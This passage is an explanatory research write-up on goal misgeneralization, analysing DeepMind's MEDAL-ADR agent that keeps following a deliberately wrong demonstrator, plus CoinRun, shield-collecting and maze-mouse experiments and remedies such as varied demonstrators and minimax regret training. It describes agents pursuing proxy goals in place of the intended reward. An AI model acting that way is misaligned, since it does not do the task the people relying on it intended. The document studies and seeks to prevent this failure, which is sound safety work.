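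The agent could even learn the whole order without exploring at all, just by keeping track of its penalties while it followed. Five spheres allow twelve circuits if direction is ignored:

1. The step from 1 to 3 earns a penalty. This rules out the six circuits in which 1 and 3 are neighbours, and six remain.
2. The step from 3 to 5 earns another. The neighbours of 3 must now be 2 and 4, which leaves two circuits.
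3. The step from 5 to 2 earns a third. Only one circuit is left, 1-2-3-4-5.

After four visits the agent has a score of −2 and has observed everything it needs to switch to the correct order. If it switched then, its score would be positive again by the seventh visit.

| Agent | Spheres visited | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an expert | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
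| Follows the anti-expert throughout | 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 | 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6, −7, −8 |
| Follows the anti-expert for four visits, then uses what the penalties imply | 1, 3, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The agent in the last row is an ideal reasoner. The example shows that the agent's inputs contained enough information to correct the mistake early in the episode. MEDAL-ADR may not have been able to use that information, since it failed in the episode without a bot.

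### What the team found in the agent's memory

The team also searched the trained network for units with a recognisable role, mainly in the belief, which is the output of the agent's memory. They reported two kinds of unit that are relevant to the wrong-demonstrator tests.

The team trained a classifier on beliefs recorded over 200 episodes to detect whether the expert bot was present. The social neurons are the few units that the classifier relied on. In MEDAL-ADR they accounted for more than 90% of the classifier's total weight, and their activity changed sharply in size or sign when the bot disappeared. To check the finding, the team replaced everything in the recorded beliefs except the social neurons with random values, and the classifier still identified whether the bot was present.

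This check altered the recordings given to the classifier but not the running agent, so it identifies where the memory holds the information without showing that these units make the agent follow. The classifier also learned only to detect whether a bot was present. The team did not train a classifier to distinguish a bot on the correct route from one on a wrong route, which would have directly tested whether the agent's memory registers that a demonstrator is unreliable.

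The goal neuron is a single unit that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active until the agent is about to leave. The team found it by examining how much each unit's activity varied over an episode. It responds to spheres whether or not they give a reward. In some episodes the agent entered the same sphere twice in a row and received no reward the second time, but the unit became active both times. It also became active when the agent was alone, so the bot's presence isn't what triggers it.

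An appendix to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that when the agent was alone, the unit responded more weakly if a visit to a sphere brought a penalty or was a repeat. Penalties did not have this effect when the expert was present. The team hypothesizes that the unit becomes active in anticipation of reward.

If the hypothesis is right, a penalty lowered the agent's expectation of reward when it was alone, but not when a demonstrator was present. That would closely fit the agent's behaviour with the anti-expert. It would also mean that the penalties did reach the agent's memory. The evidence is slight, though. It comes from graphs of a few episodes and one unit out of 512, and in the episode where the agent was penalised with a demonstrator present, the demonstrator was a noisy bot, not an anti-expert. The team did not alter the unit in a running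 agent to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. The effect could also have a more mundane cause, such as the agent entering spheres slightly differently when it follows a bot.

### How the case came to light

The team built MEDAL-ADR to learn well from demonstrators, not to exhibit this failure. They ran the episodes with wrong routes to show that the agent's behaviour depended on what the bot did. For that purpose, copying a wrong route was a good result, because it meant that information had passed from the bot to the agent.

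In the same paper's discussion of limitations, published in March 2022, the team also treats the behaviour as a safety problem, calling it "objective misgeneralisation" and citing a forthcoming paper by Shah and others, then titled *Objective misgeneralization: A consequential robustness failure*. The team found the behaviour unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and proposed training with more varied ones. Edward Hughes, one of the two corresponding authors, told Shah and colleagues about the example, and they thank him for it. Shah and colleagues renamed the problem goal misgeneralization in their own paper, which appeared in October 2022 with MEDAL-ADR as its opening example. In the accompanying blog post, they describe the behaviour as an example "that we didn't design".

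Shah and colleagues designed most of their other examples to go wrong, and they acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. In one, they trained agents in a small grid world on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. When they then ran the agents for 200 steps, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when they could have been collecting the apples that earned reward.

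MEDAL-ADR is better evidence in this respect, because its designers chose the environment, reward and curriculum for other reasons. The anti-expert is still artificial, chosen to harm a follower as much as possible. A demonstrator that is wrong at every step may be rare outside a test, and the noise results indicate that the agent copes with one that is only somewhat unreliable.

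## Whether the agent had a wrong goal, a false belief or a missing skill

Shah and colleagues say that the agent that followed the anti-expert learned the goal "imitate demonstration" instead of the intended goal, "navigate to rewarding points". Two other explanations also fit its low scores. The agent may have sought reward throughout but believed that its partner always knew where to find it, because no partner in training had been wrong. Or it may have lacked the skill to find the order alone, and so could only follow.

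These explanations call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for Alice before the pandemic. It keeps booking them during the pandemic, even though it knows she would now prefer a video call. Telling the assistant more about Alice's preferences does not help, because it already knows them but has a different aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan with two learned models, one that predicts what will happen and one that scores the outcomes. If the scoring model is biased, improving the predictions can make the outcome worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently. By contrast, an agent with a false belief about its partner does need better predictions.

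MEDAL-ADR has no such separate parts to inspect. Its training algorithm is model-free, meaning it learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of the world. A single network mixes whatever the agent knows about its partner with whatever goal it has.

### Imitation as the goal

Shah and colleagues also describe the unintended goal as following the partner, which differs slightly from imitating a demonstration. When a misleading bot left halfway through an episode, a pure follower would have had nothing left to do, but MEDAL-ADR carried on with the wrong order. When a bot switched from the correct order to a wrong one, the agent had seen two demonstrations and followed the newer one. The goal that fits both episodes is to do what the partner is doing now and, once it has gone, to repeat what it did last. This is close to what training with a disappearing bot required,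 though it sounds contrived.

The goal of imitating the bot explains the agent's behavior less well when there is no bot. An agent with only that goal would then have no reason to visit the spheres. MEDAL-ADR visited them anyway, although it could not work out the order.

This does not contradict Shah and colleagues, because they define goals relative to a setting. An agent can have one goal with a partner and another without, with no unique objective behind both. They claim only that the agent's behaviour beside the anti-expert can be viewed as imitating well. That is true, but an agent that wrongly believed its partner was on the rewarded route would imitate just as well. In the blog post published with the paper, DeepMind (2022) describes what the agent learned as a belief, writing that it "learns that following the red blob is a rewarding strategy". Wrong goal and false belief are therefore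 competing explanations only if "goal" means more than a description of behaviour, such as an aim that the agent would keep after learning the truth about its partner.

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples leaves less room for a false belief. Their shield-collecting agents saw the whole grid at every step, so they could see that no monsters were left, but they still collected too many shields. They could still have been wrong about whether monsters would return. The sphere-visiting agent, by contrast, could not see the rewarded order, which was the most important fact in its task.

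### A belief that the partner is always right

The team that built MEDAL-ADR did not propose this explanation and classed the behaviour as objective misgeneralisation. But *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* remarks in general terms that one can think of such training as producing an approximately Bayes-optimal learner from demonstrations. If that holds for MEDAL-ADR, how far the agent trusts a bot depends on how often bots were wrong in training.

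An invented example shows how little doubt an ideal reasoner would need. Suppose it starts with odds of one in a million that its bot is bad. With a good bot, each visit brings a penalty with probability 0.05, because the follower sometimes blunders into the wrong sphere. With a bad bot, the probability is 0.75. If penalties are otherwise independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.05 = 15, so after $k$ penalties in a row

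$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}=10^{-6}\times 15^{k}.$$

Following a good bot earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points per visit on average, and following a bad one earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Weighting these by the reasoner's current beliefs gives the value of following for one more visit:

| Penalties in a row | Odds that the bot is bad | Expected reward from the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 to 1 | +0.90 |
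| 3 | 0.003 to 1 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 1 | +0.83 |
| 5 | 0.76 to 1 | +0.30 |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | −0.39 |

After the sixth penalty, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the bot is bad. The reasoner should then stop following it, because even standing still, which earns 0, is better. With the anti-expert, the sixth penalty comes at the seventh visit, since the first sphere always counts as correct, and the reasoner's score is then −5. If the reasoner had started out putting the chance of a bad bot at only one in a billion, it would take eight penalties instead of six.

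If the reasoner's initial doubt is exactly zero, multiplying it by 15 leaves it at zero. The reasoner then attributes each penalty to its own mistakes, expects +0.9 from each next visit and follows the bot until the episode ends. Zero is the correct initial doubt for MEDAL-ADR's training, because every bot in it knew the order. An ideal learner trained on those tasks would have no reason to stop following the anti-expert.

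The invented 5% is also too high, because an agent that enters the same spheres in the same order as a correct bot never gets a penalty. If an agent were certain it had copied the bot perfectly and still got a penalty, it would be seeing something impossible under every training task, and it could not use Bayes' rule to decide what to conclude. A real agent can always suppose that it misjudged which sphere the bot entered. In training, a penalty beside a visible bot usually did mean that, and the agent could fix the mistake by following more closely. An agent that learned to respond to penalties this way would do well in training and very badly with the anti-expert.

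A false belief explains less well why the agent followed the bot that switched routes. For 900 steps the agent's own rewards had confirmed the correct order, and in training the order never changed within an episode. If the agent was certain that its partner was right and that the order was fixed, it had to give up one of these beliefs when the bot changed its route. It could have concluded that the bot had gone wrong and kept to the order that had been rewarded, but it followed the bot. A reasoner might do the same after deciding that the order had changed, but the Bayesian account gives no reason to prefer that conclusion, since both possibilities had zero probability in training. An agent that simply imitates faces no such conflict, so this single episode somewhat favours imitation. The goal neuron stopped responding to penalties when a demonstrator was present, which is equally slight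 evidence for the false belief.

### No way of finding the order alone

MEDAL-ADR failed without a bot, and its curriculum was built to keep it out of the phase where an agent learns to experiment. It quite possibly never learned to find an order from its own rewards.

The training objective gave it a further reason not to. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the discount factor was 0.99387 per step. In a flat world 32 metres across, a scripted player on the correct circuit reached a new sphere about every 77 steps. A reward four spheres ahead therefore counted for only about 15% of an immediate one. Experimenting means accepting penalties now for the sake of a better score later, so the training algorithm valued it less than the final score would suggest. (Spheres are closer together in smaller worlds, where the effect is weaker.)

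A missing skill explains why the agent did not find the correct order, but not why it kept collecting penalties. An agent that sought reward and realised that its partner was wrong could have stopped visiting spheres, even if it had no idea how to explore. Avoiding spheres is not hard to learn in this environment, since the agents that trained without an expert learned to do it. So the missing skill has to be combined with one of the other explanations, or with the weaker claim that the agent never learned to react to penalties while a bot was in view.

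The switching bot is a problem here too, because the agent did not need to explore in that episode. It only had to return to the order it had just been following, which it could do when a bot disappeared. But training had never required it to recall one route while a visible bot took another, and this may be a separate skill.

### Was the agent capable of the intended task?

Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task. In the anti-expert test, that task is to notice the penalties and find the right order by exploring. The capabilities they list for the agent are "traversing the environment" and "imitating another agent", and neither includes working out an order from penalties. They say the agent could "in principle" easily realise its mistake from the rewards it observes, but this shows only that the agent receives the information it needs, not that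 it has the skill to use it.

The team's likely reply is that the agent need not already be able to do the task, as long as tuning it would be quicker than learning the task from scratch. MEDAL-ADR can already get around obstacles, recognise spheres, remember an order and carry it out alone, so it only has to learn to react to penalties. The team's other experiments give this reply some support. In the four-sphere run, an agent that had learned to follow and remember went on to learn to experiment, and the team expected future work to reach that phase by fine-tuning. Learning from scratch is also easy to improve on, because agents that trained alone on five spheres never learned to score.

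Still, no measurement supports this reply. Shah and colleagues report no attempt to tune the agent, and the four-sphere run took place in a small, flat world where one penalty is enough to reveal the circuit. They acknowledge the difficulty in their flight-booking example, where they call what quick tuning could achieve a "thorny question" and settle it by assuming that one can change the assistant's three weights directly. Even then, the assistant cannot choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for daytime flights. It is an open question whether exploration in MEDAL-ADR is more like a weight that someone could adjust or a feature that the agent lacks.

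The agent in the anti-expert test plausibly meets the capability requirement, but nobody has shown that it does. The evidence is stronger for the switching-bot test, where the intended behaviour was to keep to an order that the agent had already learned. The team had shown that the agent could do this without a bot. If the result held up over many episodes, it would be a clearer case of goal misgeneralization than the one Shah and colleagues chose.

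The objection doesn't apply to Langosco and colleagues' definition, which has no capability requirement. The definition does require behaviour that looks goal-directed, and they propose a formal test for that.

### Behavioural tests for attributing a goal

The test compares two ways of explaining an agent's path $\tau$ through its environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as the output of a device, a fixed rule $d$ with no aim. Each explanation is an average over a list of candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

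$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the candidate goals were the accessible squares. A path that led reliably to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck and then wandered at random.

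If this method were applied to MEDAL-ADR, the result would depend heavily on which candidate rewards and devices were listed. The agent would count as pursuing a goal well if the rewards included "be where the partner is", but the same path could be the output of a simple rule with no aim if the devices included "go where the partner went". Langosco and colleagues say that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into the method.

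The test also does not distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. An agent that walks to the goal's old location may be pursuing that location itself or may believe that the goal is still there, and its path is the same in both cases. Langosco and colleagues suggest that, roughly, capabilities correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals correspond to understanding the reward. A false belief about a partner involves both, because a mistake about how the partner behaves leads to a mistake about which spheres give reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that, for agents that plan by proposing targets to themselves, reducing false beliefs about which targets are feasible reduces both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization.

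Behaviour is more informative when an experimenter builds a situation in which two candidate goals lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues did this with their CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going right.

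Even a careful description of an agent's preference can be wrong, though. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem about 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied this kind of choice and traced an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its target. It also found that agents that differed only in their random seed could generalise differently. The 100 seeds in the anti-expert test of MEDAL-ADR varied the episodes and not the training, so another agent trained the same way might have behaved differently.

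More recent papers disagree about how well such tests can measure goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure it objectively, even by looking inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that consistently fails to reach a goal may lack the capability rather than the goal, and proposes combining behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal representations. Neither paper is about MEDAL-ADR, but the warning applies to its agent, whose terrible scores are weak evidence that it was not seeking reward. The sceptical argument seems less damaging here because, even if "goal" is partly a choice of description, the three explanations make different, checkable predictions about what the agent would do after certain changes.

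### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these experiments would need only the existing agent and environment.

- **Tuning.** Continue the agent's training with a mixture of reliable and unreliable bots, and train a fresh network on the same mixture. If the trained agent learns to leave bad bots in a small fraction of the time, it meets Shah and colleagues' capability requirement. Success would not distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief, because new weights could change either.
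- **A second disappearance.** Repeat the switching-bot episode in many worlds, then remove the bot after its wrong half. If the agent goes back to the rewarded order, it had remembered that order all along and had let the visible bot override it.
- **A slow expert.** Let the agent see several full circuits from a slow but correct bot. An agent that wants to stay with its partner will keep to the bot's pace, whereas one that uses the bot for information has every reason to run ahead.
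- **False rewards.** Change only the reward that the network receives as input. If false penalties never make the agent leave a correct bot, it is ignoring reward while it has a partner. If they sometimes do, it weighs the evidence, and an absolute belief in its partner is ruled out.

None of these fully separates a goal of repeating the demonstrated order from a fixed belief that the demonstrated order earns reward. With a single bot, both lead to the same actions in every episode, because no penalty can change the belief. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

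MEDAL-ADR is convenient for testing whether the agent has a false belief, because its network has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward, and both read from the same memory. Researchers could record the reward estimate while the agent follows the anti-expert. If the estimate stays high after many penalties, the network still predicts reward from following, as a false belief would imply. If the estimate falls and the agent follows anyway, imitation no longer depends on expected reward.

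When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable in CoinRun, the part of the network that estimated reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the part that chose actions moved the agent through it. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so examining one may not reveal what drives the other.

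## Agents trained with other demonstrators, including unreliable ones

MEDAL-ADR's curriculum made the expert bot less dependable as training went on, but only by changing how fast it moved and how often it disappeared. Whenever the bot was visible, it was on the right route. An agent with different social experience might have learned when to stop following. Evidence on this comes from other socially trained agents and from simpler games in which researchers varied the training.

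### Demonstrators that leave and demonstrators that mislead

Borsa, Piot and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a grid world that also contained an expert. The agents earned reward only for reaching a goal location, and they learned to find and follow the expert. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* recounts that agents trained in a four-room maze followed the expert through a nine-room maze without further training. When Borsa and colleagues removed the expert for part of the training, the agents learned to solve the nine-room maze by themselves.

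Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the two-dimensional game GoalCycle, on which DeepMind modelled its sphere world. They added an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict its next observation, and they too left the expert out of some training episodes. Their agents learned from experts and coped better with unfamiliar tasks. On problems that were hard to explore, they outperformed agents trained alone.

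Neither agent could watch a route and repeat it later in the same episode, so neither could have kept following a wrong route from memory, as MEDAL-ADR did.

Both groups taught their agents to cope without an expert, which is different from teaching them to reject one. An agent can learn to act alone when nobody is in view and still follow anyone it sees. So although Borsa and colleagues' agent could act independently in an empty maze, it might still have followed a guide that was walking the wrong way.

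*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes FCP, a method that Strouse and colleagues published in 2021 for a grid-world version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They trained an agent with a population of other agents and earlier, less trained copies of those agents, and this variety helped it work well with human players. The partners differed in skill but shared the goal of cooking the same meals, so the agent never had to decide whether a partner was misleading it.

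In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied generations of agents that learn from their predecessors. They report that performance improves across generations when training balances learning from others with learning alone, whereas MEDAL-ADR's curriculum deliberately favoured learning from others. An agent that only copied its predecessor could never surpass it, so the improvement suggests that the agents in the generational study departed from their demonstrators when doing so helped. It doesn't show how they would act beside a partner that was wrong at every step.

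### What the proposed remedy would teach

The DeepMind team suggested training the agent with a variety of demonstrators, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. They hypothesized that it would learn selective social learning, deciding what to learn from which demonstrator and when to explore by itself. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion, but they used CoinRun, not MEDAL-ADR, to test whether more varied training helps. Neither paper reports retraining the agent this way and then pairing it with an anti-expert.

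The two kinds of demonstrator in the proposal would teach different lessons. Noisy ones teach an agent to tolerate penalties. Take the ideal reasoner from the earlier example, for which a bad bot brings a penalty on 75% of visits and a good one on 5%. If 1% of the bots in training are bad, the odds that its partner is bad after $k$ penalties in a row are

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 15^{k}.$$

The reasoner should stop following once these odds pass 1.8, which happens at the second penalty. If the good bots make mistakes that bring a penalty on 20% of visits, each penalty multiplies the odds by only 3.75, and the reasoner should leave only after four in a row. If noise were added without any misleading bots, the reasoner would have no reason to leave.

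How much a demonstrator with another objective teaches depends on what that objective is. Suppose the designers give the bot its own order, chosen at random from the eleven wrong circuits of five spheres. Every step between two spheres that are neighbours in the rewarded circuit earns a follower +1, and every other step costs 1 point. Ignoring the free point for the first sphere, the possible circuits work out as follows:

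| Steps of the bot's circuit that are also in the rewarded circuit | Number of such circuits | Follower's reward per lap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the expert) | 1 | +5 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 (the anti-expert) | 1 | −5 |

A follower still scores slightly above zero on five of the eleven wrong circuits. On average across all eleven, it loses about 0.09 points per visit, compared with a full point when it follows the anti-expert. An agent trained with bots that take these circuits would therefore gain a lot by finding the right order, but very little by only ceasing to follow. If exploring is hard to learn, the agent might go on following nearly every demonstrator.

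Too many bad demonstrators could teach an agent to avoid the spheres altogether, as the agents trained without an expert did. If a share $\alpha$ of the bots are anti-experts and the rest are experts, an agent that always follows earns about $1-2\alpha$ points per visit in the long run. When $\alpha$ is above one half, following loses points unless the agent has learned to tell the bots apart. It may therefore be better to teach following with good experts and add bad demonstrators later.

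MEDAL-ADR's training program would also need a new way of choosing tasks, because the CT score goes wrong when the demonstrator's own score is negative. An anti-expert scores −8 over ten visits. An agent that follows it, remembers its route and scores 0 when alone gets

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{\tfrac12\,(-8-8)-0}{-8}=1,$$

which is the mark of perfect cultural transmission. An agent that recovered and scored +4 in both versions with the anti-expert would get −0.5. The curriculum would treat the copying as a success and move on to harder worlds, and it would treat the recovery as a failure and retreat to easier ones.

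### Variety in CoinRun

The closest direct test of more varied training is Shah and colleagues' replication of the CoinRun experiment. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agent failed in the same way as Langosco and colleagues' agent. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably hitting the coin by accident as it passed. They then trained agents on wider ranges of coin positions and averaged the test rewards over 1,000 episodes. An agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

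That variety moved the coin only a short distance, but it did so often. The program placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a range from 80% to 100% allows three positions, two of them short of the end. The coin was therefore not at the end in roughly two-thirds of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, which suggests that the problem is relatively easy to reduce in CoinRun.

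Longer training episodes also corrected the behavior of the shield-collecting agents. Agents trained on 100-step episodes sometimes saw the grid after all the monsters had gone, and in the 200-step test they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In both games the agent could see what it needed, a coin or an absence of monsters, and already knew how to act on it. MEDAL-ADR would have to learn a longer procedure, in which it notices that its penalties come from more than small mistakes, leaves its partner, and works out the correct order without any visible clue to it. Success in CoinRun is encouraging for the idea of changing which goal an agent learns, but it is weaker evidence that varied partners would teach MEDAL-ADR the procedure it lacks.

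Designers also have to guess which kinds of variety will matter. Shah and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty, since a training set always holds some features of the world fixed. With five spheres, for example, the steps that the anti-expert never takes are exactly the steps of the rewarded circuit. An agent trained only with experts and anti-experts could therefore learn to do the opposite of any partner it is penalized for following. It would pass the anti-expert test but fail with a bot that was wrong on two steps out of five.

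### Why average reward tolerates a rare failure

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how common the revealing situations have to be. It considers a collection of levels, each a fully specified situation, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular place. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, scaled to between 0 and 1. A proxy goal is a second reward function that mostly favours the same behaviour, such as "go to the corner" when the cheese is usually in the corner.

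A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a reward under the true goal that is more than $C$ below the maximum. $C$-distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and the remaining levels are non-distinguishing.

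Real training never finds the exact optimum, so the paper assumes only that it finds some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Consider a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole range of rewards. If $V^*$ is the best possible average in training, the proxy policy earns at least

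$$V^* - \alpha\cdot 1 .$$

When $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this is within the tolerance, so training may stop at this policy. In deployment the policy can lose more than $C$ on each distinguishing level, and hence more than $\beta C$ on average. The theorem shows that such a policy meets the training objective within the tolerance, but not that training will select it, which depends on inductive biases that the theorem leaves out.

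Rare anti-expert episodes illustrate the argument. In the earlier ten-visit example, an agent with the proxy goal "do what the partner does" scores +10 with an expert and −8 with an anti-expert. The careful agent scores +4 with an anti-expert, because it learns the order from its first three penalties. It still scores +10 with an expert, since it receives no penalties that would change its behavior.

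| Share of training episodes with an anti-expert | Follower's average | Careful agent's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.982 | 9.994 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 9.82 | 9.94 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 6 |

MEDAL-ADR's training corresponds to the top row, where both agents score the same on the objective. At 1%, the careful agent scores higher, but only by about a hundredth of the total. A training run that ends within 0.2 points of the best average could produce either agent.

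An ideal reasoner that knew 1% of bots were bad would stop following a bot after two penalties, but an approximate learner trained with the same 1% may never learn to do so. Any positive share of anti-experts is enough to rule out blind following for an exact maximiser, whereas an approximate one needs a share large enough for the loss to noticeably lower its average reward. Advice to train an agent with some bad demonstrators is therefore incomplete unless it specifies their share.

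### Why worst-case regret does not

Regret is the shortfall from the best reward achievable in a level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training aims to find the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best possible result on a level. It works as if an adversary kept finding the levels where the current policy has the most regret and made the agent train on them. If a mouse runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse goes for the cheese.

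If the agent can see which level it is in, a policy that does the best thing in every level has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Its average reward is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under any mixture of those levels, however rare the revealing levels were in the designers' original mixture. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also proves a converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under every mixture must be an approximate solution of the minimax regret problem.

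Maximising the worst-case reward would not have the same effect. If the cheese is walled off in some mazes, every policy scores 0 there, so all policies have the same worst case, and a mouse that always runs to the corner ranks as high as any other. Regret is zero for every policy in those mazes because no policy could do better, so they don't affect the comparison.

The spheres task doesn't meet one condition of the simple proof, because the rewarded order is part of the level and the agent can't see it. Regret compares the agent with the policy that does best on that level, which here goes straight round the correct circuit and scores +10. When paired with an anti-expert, the follower has a regret of 18 and the careful agent has a regret of 6. The careful agent is still the better choice under minimax regret, however often anti-experts appear, but no agent can have zero regret for every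 hidden order.

The paper's theorem for hidden levels allows for this. The bound on the shortfall grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the gap between the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve and the lowest regret achievable on the levels met in deployment. Suppose the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 6. With a good expert, zero regret is possible, so $g$ is 6, and an agent could lose up to 6 points when accompanied by a good expert and still count as a solution. Training against the worst case could thus produce an agent that handles bad guides well but makes poor use of good ones. The paper points to a refinement that would address this by requiring policies that tie on the worst case to also do well on less severe ones.

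### What the gridworld experiments found

The experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* put a mouse in randomly generated mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The cheese usually lay in the top-left corner in one game and on a dish in another. In a third game, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Its training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but its test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also used 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

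They compared three ways of choosing what to train on:

- Domain randomisation draws every level from the fixed mixture.
- Prioritised level replay keeps a store of levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, which lets it produce more levels of a troublesome kind.

Mice trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal in the corner and keys games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The 2% that Langosco and colleagues found sufficient in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

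The regret-based methods usually needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them taught the mouse to go for the cheese when these levels made up 1% of the mixture, and some did so at lower shares. As the theory predicts, they worked by training on distinguishing levels far more often than these levels occurred in the original mixture.

These methods still fell short of the theorem's guarantee. Prioritised replay can only repeat levels that have already appeared, so it helps little when distinguishing levels are very rare and not at all when they never occur. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments, because the researchers chose edits that never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed edits that could, some versions prevented the failure even though the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

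The other weakness was in estimating regret. The practical estimator treats the highest score the agent has reached on a level as the best possible score. In the keys game, a test-like level has few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score there. The estimator then underestimates the best possible score, and the adversary fails to select the level. ACCEL with this estimator did worse than plain domain randomisation in that game. When the researchers computed the true best score with a graph algorithm, ACCEL resisted goal misgeneralization in all three games, even with as few as 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

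Both weaknesses would matter for the spheres. MEDAL-ADR's curriculum varied the world and the bot's speed and visibility, but not whether its route was correct. An adversary restricted to those settings could never have produced an anti-expert, however well it estimated regret. The designers would first have to let the adversary change the demonstrator's route. The practical estimator would probably fail as well, because an agent that always follows its partner never scores well beside an anti-expert, so there would be no record of a better score. But the designers know the rewarded order, so they could run a scripted expert through the same world and use its score as a good approximation of the best one.

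The paper assumes that designers can train agents in revealing levels once they find them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions hold in a simulator with a fixed scoring rule, but they are harder to guarantee when the demonstrators are people or the reward comes from human judgement.

The mice also had an easier task than MEDAL-ADR. They saw the whole maze, and their networks had no memory. A mouse trained to pursue the cheese had nothing left to infer during the episode. The experiments suggest that regret-based training can change what an agent pursues, but they don't show whether it can teach an agent to recognize within an episode that its demonstrator is bad.

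### Asking someone else

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask for help without changing how it was trained. They trained one CoinRun agent in the usual way, with the coin at the end of each level, and a second agent, which served as the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent seemed unsure, the expert chose the next action for it. They ran each experiment on 1,000 random seeds.

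Letting the agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain improved its results over no help. This held for five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions. But with these measures, the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already run past the coin. A detector of unusual observations did better than these measures, but no better than asking at random moments, which brought in the expert early.

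To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate chooser directly on the test levels. A chooser given the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. One given only the agent's internal features called the expert more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps, against 6.1% when it was in view), and tended to do so near ledges. They infer that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. Training never required the agent to look for the coin, so it didn't reward features that track it.

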